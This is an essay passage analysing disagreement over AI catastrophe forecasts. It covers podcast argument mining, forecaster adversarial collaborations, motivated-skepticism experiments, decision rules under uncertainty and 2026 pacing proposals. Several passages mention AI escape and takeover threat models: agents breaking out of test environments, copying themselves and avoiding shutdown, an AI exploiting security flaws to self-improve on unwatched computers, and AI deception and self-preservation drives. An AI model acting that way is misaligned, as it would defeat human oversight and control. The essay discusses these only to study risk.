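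Forecasts about society have a different record. Todd, who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, though revenue grew faster than most of them expected. On regulation, the expert panel gave even odds that the American, British or EU authorities would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as blocking an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments can act quickly. People can therefore be badly wrong about AI's capabilities and roughly right about society's response, or the reverse.

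There is no forecasting record for catastrophe itself, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, skill at forecasting such rare events is very hard to measure. But expectations about the pace of AI progress still affect estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For the years up to 2100, the median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

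We can use these figures to calculate how much a better forecast of capabilities should change an estimate of risk. Suppose someone accepts both and, for simplicity, considers only those two scenarios. If the events of 2026 raise her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is a big increase, but even certainty about rapid progress would raise her estimate only to 10%. To reach Yudkowsky's figures, she would also have to change her mind about what happens once such systems exist.

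The 2022 tournament had a similar result. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Their slow timelines therefore explain part of the disagreement, and most of the rest is about whether AGI would be deadly. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people and how much it matters that current ones seem fairly nice, so Kokotajlo could be right about when AGI will arrive even if Erdil is right about how dangerous it will be.

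The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so an optimist who relies on their 0.38% should raise it somewhat. The superforecasters' own answers suggest a figure closer to 1%. A pessimist who predicted the speed correctly deserves more trust about when powerful AI will arrive, but still needs separate evidence that it would cause a catastrophe.

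## How participants in the debate actually argue

The examples so far come from a few prominent people, and critics picked many of them because they were striking, so they can't show how common selective skepticism is. Some researchers have studied arguments about AI more systematically, and psychologists have spent decades studying why people doubt unwelcome claims more than welcome ones.

### Arguments on a podcast

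In the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed what guests said about AI in almost 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and settled the final version. Each premise was labelled as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, value judgement or definition.

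The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
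|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests therefore disagreed mainly about what will happen and why. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, which would be surprising if optimists generally declined to make forecasts. Across all topics, guests stated about 95% of their forecasts explicitly, and the models inferred the rest. But a selective skeptic also tells opponents that such forecasts are impossible, and the researchers didn't count how often anyone did that.

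The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. The disagreements have three root causes, which concern how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, for instance by using well-behaved AIs against rogue ones. Neither man's argument, as the models extracted it, includes the premise that AI's future is unpredictable. Both men make forecasts and give reasons for them, so this looks like ordinary disagreement.

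LeCun and Yampolskiy set very different standards for safety. LeCun is satisfied if people can keep correcting mistakes, as engineers did with jet engines. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee, which he compares to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, nobody can guarantee safety, but that is a much weaker claim than that disaster is nearly certain. His 99.99% chance of extinction within a century would require a constant risk of almost 9% a year.

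Another pair comes closer to selective skepticism. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about existential risk are speculation, not science, because they have no testable hypotheses. Yudkowsky, in his episode, described a fairly specific scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches a less closely watched group of computers and improves itself there. Koçak and her colleagues write that this dispute is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence.

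In June 2023, the month of his interview, Andreessen also published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Some of its predictions are testable, such as much faster productivity growth, but the one in the title is no easier to test than Yudkowsky's. The podcast study couldn't detect this double standard because it compares Andreessen only with other people.

The method has other weaknesses for finding inconsistency. The models filled in unstated premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, and 76% of conclusions had at least one such premise, so the models may have repaired some bad arguments. They also had no separate category for disputes about standards of evidence. The researchers left out 40 pairs in which the same person gave both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion, which made sense for studying disagreement, but those pairs would be a good first place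 to look for double standards.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check the comparisons between speakers, which produced the figures in the table. One host's guests also aren't a representative sample of people who argue about AI.

### Forecasters who tried to change each other's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

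Over eight weeks the participants debated on a forum and held regular video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, humanity would go extinct or suffer a collapse lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled a large human population wouldn't have counted.

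The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this seems to have come from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the political response to AI that spring, and another had shifted some probability towards an AI takeover, which the definition left out. Although the skeptics' median rose, their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

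Participants in projects of this kind, which psychologists call adversarial collaborations, often fail to persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scholars who had completed one most often came away with a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner.

Both groups could summarise most of the other's arguments, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the worried group's case left out its argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The skeptics' own favourite argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

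The argument that catastrophe is unlikely and the argument that survival is unlikely use the same arithmetic. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 33%, and the same calculation gives 33% for survival if that requires five things to go right. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one calculation leaves out other routes to its outcome. It is selective to find this kind of multiplication convincing only when it makes the other side's outcome look unlikely.

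Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader objected that we can't call this a difference in worldview until we know whether these people trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, it may be special pleading. We could also ask whether the skeptics distrust long theoretical arguments that are reassuring. The institute listed only the question about the worried group for later study.

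The skeptics often stressed that long-range forecasting is unreliable, but they gave such forecasts when asked. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within a thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. The skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried group expected this in 2045. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about timing, which makes most of the skeptics weak skeptics in the sense used earlier.

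### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The table shows the median estimate of existential catastrophe that each group said it would give if the event happened. The groups started at about 25% and 0.1%. "Alignment" means giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Skeptics | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
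| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild" | 25% | 1% | Unsettled |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% | Due in 2030 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% | Unsettled |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% | No |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year | 40% | 0.2% | No |
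| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | Yes, in effect |

The clearest change since 2023 is in mathematics, where an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Neither group thought progress in mathematics would matter much to the risk. The skeptics said they would worry less if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, but investment has risen instead.

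The question about copying, resources and shutdown would narrow the gap between a typical pair the most, but only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that change would come from the worried group becoming less worried if evaluators didn't find these abilities. AI agents have since broken out of test environments, but an escape doesn't show that they have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown meant. It could be as easy as running several copies that restart one another, or as hard as infiltrating secure private computers. The wording is loose enough that each side could interpret the same finding in its own favour.

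For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said they wouldn't change their views at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. This may be reasonable if the skeptics distrust those researchers' methods, but it leaves few people whom both sides would believe.

People also aren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. Asked how likely a catastrophe would be if two AI disasters with rising death tolls happened, the worried group gave a median estimate of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. They had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

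### Clusters of belief among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI experience, mostly academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

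Someone who thinks AIs will be tools without goals can consistently expect them to be easy to turn off. Other answers fit together less well. In the survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because they could be thinking of catastrophes caused by less advanced AI, but it would be worth asking them.

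The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship where he worked.

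Participants in the survey reported what they believed, but not what standard of evidence they used. A useful check would be to compare their answers to two nearly opposite statements, that AIs will be tools without goals and that advanced AIs will develop drives of their own. Someone who really thinks such things are unpredictable should choose the neutral answer to both.

### Experiments on motivated skepticism

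In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so that a preference for one method couldn't explain the students' ratings. Students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, supporters and opponents said their views had become more extreme.

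The second finding, that people's views became more polarised, has held up less well than the first, that people rate agreeable evidence more highly. Lord and his colleagues had asked students how much their views had changed. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence, and didn't find the polarisation that people reported. In three large survey experiments published in 2020, including one on the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people on both sides generally moved a little towards the evidence they had read. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that American liberals and conservatives favoured agreeable evidence to a similar degree.

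Ditto and David Lopez had studied the habit in a 1992 paper, where they called it "motivated skepticism". In two of their three experiments, students tested their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that no change meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting that the test had finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that could have affected the result.

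It isn't obvious how motivated skepticism applies to AI, because we can't tell which conclusion a person would prefer just from which future they would prefer. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and that preference alone should make most people too doubtful about catastrophe. But someone who has built a career and friendships around preventing catastrophe may not want to hear that the danger is small, while an investor in AI has the opposite incentive.

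### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

People can have good reason to check a surprising result more carefully, even if they don't care what the answer is. A student who feels healthy should be suspicious of a positive test for an illness, because most students who feel healthy don't have it.

The same description fits the death penalty experiment. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the penalty deters murder. She thinks any given study has an 80% chance of being sound and reporting the truth, and that otherwise its result is a coin toss. If a study finds deterrence, Bayes' rule gives an 88% chance that it was sound. If an identical study finds no deterrence, that chance is only 44%. An opponent who starts at 10% and applies the same standard should judge the studies the other way round.

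The unwelcome study should still lower this reader's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 50%. If she reads one study of each kind, she should end up back at 90%. In this example, therefore, her prior belief justifies the unequal scrutiny but not ending up more confident than she began. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that even polarisation can be rational under some other assumptions, for instance when people disagree about how the evidence arises.

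Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on political bias can't separate what people want to be true from what they already believe, because the two usually go together. The same problem affects the AI debate. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics and the worried group in their study both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it was that humans would keep living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

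Weak skeptics, who can say that catastrophe is unlikely and explain why, can reasonably treat an argument for catastrophe as suspicious because its conclusion is improbable. Strong skeptics can't use this defence, because they think nobody can estimate how probable catastrophe is.

### An experiment that would test for a double standard

None of these studies tested whether the same person applies one standard to both kinds of forecast. Researchers could do so by showing each participant matched pairs of forecasts, such as a 90% chance that humans will have lost control of AI by 2070 and a 90% chance that they won't have. Both forecasts would rely on the same kind of evidence and come with equally long arguments. Participants would see them a few weeks apart, mixed in with forecasts on other subjects, so that the match wasn't obvious.

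Participants who rejected a forecast would choose their main reason from a short list: nobody can predict this so far ahead, the evidence points the other way, or the argument has a specific flaw. Their prior beliefs could justify saying the evidence points against only one of the two forecasts, but not calling only one unpredictable, because both are about the same event in the same year.

Some people would answer inconsistently out of carelessness, but carelessness should affect welcome and unwelcome forecasts about equally. Suppose that 40 of 200 participants called only one forecast in the pair unpredictable, and that for 30 of those 40 it was the forecast they disliked. If carelessness were the only cause, 30 or more of the 40 would single out the disliked forecast in about one experiment in 900. Researchers could compare optimists with pessimists in the same way, though they would need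 more participants to detect a small difference.

Optimists and pessimists should write the forecasts together, so that neither side can complain that its arguments were weaker. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) is a precedent from research on politics. It tested three competing hypotheses about ideology and resistance to evidence on 6,181 Americans, with plans registered in advance. A similar study of AI forecasts could also include questions about pensions or climate, to find out whether people who reject long-range predictions about AI also reject them on other subjects.

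## What a consistent position has to state

A person can expect catastrophe, or expect to avoid it, without being selective. To show that they aren't, they have to state five things:

1. A credence or credence range for catastrophe, and the range this implies for its absence.
2. One standard of evidence for forecasts of both outcomes.
3. The reference classes they used, and how much weight they gave each.
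4. A decision rule, separate from the belief.
5. The observations that would change their estimate, named in advance.

### A credence range and its assumptions

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1% to 20% puts the chance of avoiding it at 80% to 99%. They also need to say what they assume people will do about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. That seems right, but it is a reason to give two estimates instead of none, perhaps one for a race and one for a slower approach. His view that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is also a forecast.

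Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100% still has to act, and their choices may imply a narrower range. If they reject a precaution that would be worth its cost at any risk above 5%, they are acting as though the risk is below 5%, unless they have another reason to refuse.

One objection to credence ranges is that they permit almost any action. Under the most lenient decision rule, an action is acceptable if at least one probability in the range makes it the best choice. A range of 1% to 99% could then justify either banning AI research or subsidising it.

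In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga showed that this leniency can cost people money. Suppose you put the probability of some event between 10% and 80%. One bet loses you $10 if the event happens and wins you $15 if it doesn't. A second wins you $15 if it happens and loses you $10 if it doesn't. Each bet is unfavorable at some probability in your range, so you are allowed to refuse both, even though taking both would earn you $5 whether or not the event happens.

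The same leniency makes it easy to be selective. A minister could cite the 1% when a company asks for permission to train a larger model and the 20% when the security services ask for money. To avoid this, the minister would have to choose one decision rule and apply it to the whole range every time.

### Averages and middle values

Some decision rules need a single figure, and the choice of figure matters a lot when the range is wide. The health economist Alex Bates illustrates this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) with a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. He split catastrophe from out-of-control AI into six steps and asked how likely each was if the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the typical answers gives 18.7%. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the typical answer was 23.2%.

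A computer then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying them. Just over half of the forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. Bates summarised the forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, and got 1.6%. The simple average of the forecasts is about 9.6%.

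Someone who finds each synthetic forecast equally credible should still use the simple average, so their probability of catastrophe is 9.6%, not 1.6%. If a fair coin decides whether a machine has a 50% or a 0.1% chance of exploding, the geometric mean of the odds gives a 3% chance of explosion, but about 25% of such machines will explode.

Critics also questioned the random mixing, which treats a person's answers to different steps as unrelated. Suppose Ann gives each of the six steps a 20% chance and Ben gives each 90%. Ann's overall risk estimate is 0.006% and Ben's is 53%. Someone who thinks either of them could be right about everything should average the two estimates and get 27%. Mixing their answers step by step gives 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the simple average rose from 9.6% to about 17%.

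Bates mainly argued that no single average is enough. If we probably live in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one, the two would need different policies, and funders should spend more on finding out which one we live in. This advice is sound whichever average one prefers.

A wide range of probabilities can also produce an alarming average from almost no evidence. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, titotal (2024) imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, so he spreads his credence evenly over a hundred powers of ten, from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the average is 1 in 230, and the journalist prints that as his prediction. About nine tenths of the average comes from the 1% of his credence that he gave to risks between 10% and 100%.

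One reader objected to the cosmologist's starting distribution but not to the averaging. The cosmologist meant the distribution to express ignorance, but the average depends heavily on the lower limit he happened to choose. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ would have given an average of 1 in 23, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would have given 1 in 2,300. Anyone who averages over a very wide range should explain what supports the top of it, because most of the average comes from there.

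### One standard for both outcomes

A strict standard of evidence widens the range of plausible risk estimates but doesn't shift it towards safety. Suppose someone accepts only forecasting methods that have a measured record on similar questions. That excludes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about an AI's goals, as well as the argument that developers will learn to detect deception because customers want reliable products. Little then remains to justify either a low or a high estimate.

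A looser standard allows theoretical arguments, so each side then has to answer the other's. People can check whether they are being consistent by writing down their standard first and then applying it to the argument they like best.

The same applies to reference classes. In the earlier calculation, increasing the weight on successor species from 1% to 10% raised the estimated risk from 2% to 10%, so anyone who cites past inventions should say how much weight they give those inventions. Someone who thinks no past cases are relevant can give them all zero weight, but then needs other support for the estimate.

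### Three decision rules

If people don't separate the decision rule from the belief, they may let the response they want change the probability they state. A cautious person who believes the risk is 5% might say 20% to get a stronger response, and someone who dislikes regulation might say 0.1%.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and delaying AI development would cause a loss of 0.5 units and cut the risk by a tenth, for instance from 10% to 9%. If the risk without a delay is p, the expected loss is 100p without the delay and 0.5 + 90p with it. The two are equal when p is 5%.

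| Risk without delay | Expected loss without delay | Expected loss with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 18.5 |

For someone whose range is 1% to 20%, the answer depends on the rule.

The expected value rule is to choose the option with the lowest average loss, which requires weighting the figures in the range. If they are all equally likely, the average risk is 10.5% and the rule favors the delay. If the weight is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is 6.3% and the rule still favors the delay. The median in that case is 4.5%, so anyone who mistakenly used it instead of the average would reject the delay. Someone who gives 80% credence to a risk of 1% and 20% to a risk of 20% gets an average of 4.8% and should reject the delay.

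A second rule is to avoid the worst case by comparing the options at the most dangerous figure in the range. At 20%, the delay is better by 1.5 units. The rule has to compare expected losses, not outcomes, because the worst outcome is to accept the losses from delay and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Someone who ignored probabilities would therefore never take a precaution that might fail.

A third rule is to choose an option that does tolerably well across the whole range, such as one that is never more than one unit worse than the alternative. The delay meets that standard because it is at most 0.4 units worse, whereas not delaying is 1.5 units worse at 20%.

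If the downside of the delay is 1.2 units, the rules give different answers. Avoiding the worst case still favours the delay, which is 0.8 units better than not delaying at a risk of 20%. Expected value now counts against it at the average risk of 10.5%. The third rule also counts against it, because at a risk of 1% it is 1.1 units worse than not delaying.

All of the rules have awkward cases. titotal tests expected value with a device that would certainly protect the cosmologist's universe from a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. Under expected value, he should switch it on because 1 in 1,000 is less than 1 in 230, but titotal would refuse. If the rule is to avoid the worst case, whoever adds the most frightening figure to the range controls the decision. The third rule depends on someone deciding what is tolerable.

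The example also shows how much research is worth. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Delaying without knowing which gives an expected loss of 9.95 units. Someone who found out first could skip the delay if the risk was 1%, saving 0.4 units. That would happen half the time, so the research is worth up to 0.2 units on average, almost half the loss caused by the delay itself.

### Policies that might backfire

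The calculation so far assumes that the delay reduces the risk, but a delay might increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the delay cuts the risk by a tenth with probability q and otherwise raises it by a tenth. The delay is then worthwhile only if p is above 5% ÷ (2q − 1).

| Confidence that delay reduces the risk | Risk above which delay pays |
|---|---|
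| 100% | 5% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 62.5% | 20% |
| 50% or less | Never |

Under the expected value rule, someone whose range is 1% to 20% should therefore reject the delay unless they are more than 62.5% confident that it would help. Avoiding the worst case now also counts against the delay, because at a risk of 20%, a delay that backfires has an expected loss of 22.5 units, compared with 20 for doing nothing.

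A consistent skeptic about forecasts therefore has to be skeptical of forecasts about policies too. A pessimist who says that nobody can predict AI, so we should pause, is predicting that a pause would reduce the danger. Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible is also a prediction. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason depends on a forecast of how several governments would behave.

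### Observations named in advance

People who say beforehand what would change their minds can't easily reinterpret the evidence afterwards. They also have to make their possible future estimates consistent with their present one. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks a safety test has a 30% chance of going badly. If a bad result would raise her estimate to 25%, a good result has to lower it to about 3.6%, because the probability-weighted average of the two must be 10%. In the original delay example, a bad result would favour a delay and a good one would count against it, so the test is worth running before she decides.

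Pessimists who expect a dangerous AI to behave perfectly until it can win will find it difficult to say what would change their minds, because good behaviour would not count against their view. They need to name other evidence, such as whether researchers can read a model's goals from its internal workings. Optimists who expect every failure to be fixable should name a failure that would change their minds and that people would survive to observe.

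*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written record for people who decide whether to deploy AI. In it, the decision-maker describes the decision, why they framed it that way, the system and its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They must then show that they can explain, question and revise the reasoning. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robot company and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they haven't yet tested how well real decision-makers understand such a record.

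The list of things not understood would be especially useful against selective skepticism. If nobody knows whether developers could detect deception by a superintelligence, both optimists and pessimists should list that as unknown.

### The burden of proof

Even people who agree on all this may disagree about who has to justify themselves. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, gives a deliberately minimal argument for worrying about AI:

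1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time, and a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves slowly, people could gradually lose power to it.
4. Credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment call for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell thinks we should be concerned even if there is only a 1% chance that a technology we can't be confident of surviving will arrive within a decade. One reader replied that the chance in any given decade was far below 1%, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes an extraordinary claim. Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress in AI isn't a typical decade. He also distinguished claiming that something will happen from claiming that it has a credible chance of happening.

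Someone who denies that an outcome has even a 1% chance must be more than 99% sure that it won't happen. One reader's main evidence for such confidence was that language models were the wrong technology for superintelligence, which is much harder to maintain now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Another reader objected that a 2% forecast for the next decade is unfalsifiable because its author could still claim to have been right if nothing happened, but the same is true of a 0.002% forecast.

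Chappell's argument doesn't support precautions with very large downsides, and it doesn't specify what form the response should take. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk is 0.1%. In the delay example, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 0.01 units, a fiftieth of the loss from the delay. The argument therefore works well for research and for safeguards with small downsides, but it needs higher figures to justify a long delay.

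The opposing view is that restrictions need justification. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much individual liberty anyone should give up for the sake of AI risk. It recommends dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts and concentrating on harms people can already observe. This position is consistent if it applies equally to low-confidence long-range forecasts of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who favor restrictions.

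Caution also has risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress but recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, any delay will lead to some deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a rule against taking serious risks would forbid both acting and not acting, since either can be dangerous.

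Another worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could justify anything. titotal imagines an official who is 99% sure that the danger from AI is nonsense but sees a 1% chance that a new data centre will kill everyone. An expected value calculation could favour bombing the data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war, and titotal thinks that would be crazy.

A 1% risk isn't tiny. Most people insure their homes against fire, which has a chance of well under 1% in any year. A fixed cut-off for ignoring risks doesn't work, because someone who ignored every risk below 0.1% could divide a 5% danger into a hundred separate dangers of 0.05% and ignore them all. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence as the proposed action becomes more drastic. For example, a 1% credence based on little more than a hunch can justify inspecting a data centre, but not bombing it.

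Reversibility doesn't settle the dispute, because both delaying and proceeding can have irreversible effects. Requiring whoever wants to do something irreversible to justify it works well when the choice is between a short delay and extinction, since a government can end the delay after, say, sixty days. But deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. Nor can anyone recall an openly released model.

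Reversibility is a matter of degree, and judging it often requires the forecasts in dispute. For example, one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists is whether people could switch off a superintelligence. Still, both developers and regulators should have stronger evidence before taking steps that would be harder to undo.

### Testing and waiting periods in 2026

People with different estimates of the risk can still agree on a policy if it costs little enough. A measure that costs c units and cuts the risk by a fraction r is worth adopting when the risk is above c/(100r). If safety testing costs 0.05 units and cuts the risk by a tenth, that threshold is 0.5%, so people whose estimates range from 1% to 20% should all support it. They still have to agree that the risk isn't far below 0.5% and that testing helps.

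Several of Amodei's 2026 proposals are of this kind. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that leading developers publish test results and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and wider measures to control the pace of progress.

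The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build better ones. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the company's waiting period could grow over time.

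Someone who puts the risk at 1% can support outside testing because they expect it to reassure people, and someone at 20% can support it because they expect it to find problems. A waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor. A government could easily shorten or abandon either measure if it proved useless.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the plan is far too weak. In September he had compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add only twelve weeks. The proposed legal minimum would add a year to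 a year and a half, which could make a real difference if evaluators used the time well.

Other critics object to the source of the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Scientific American reported in June, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, that skeptics saw an earlier Anthropic call to prepare for a slowdown as possible business strategy, because it came days after the company filed to go public. These are good reasons to want the government, not Anthropic, to write and enforce the rules, but they aren't evidence about the size of the risk, because a company can profit from a true warning.

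Another concern is the burden on smaller companies. Some bills exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the cost of complying. By December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) was reporting a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A policy that suits both people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 20% will often do too little by the second group's estimate. Suppose a much longer delay would halve the risk but do 5% as much harm as the catastrophe itself. The delay would be worthwhile if the risk were above 10%, so Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would generally support it. His reason for rejecting a pause therefore has to be that it would fail, backfire, or do much more harm than this. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe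 that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if they know in advance which findings would lead it to that conclusion.
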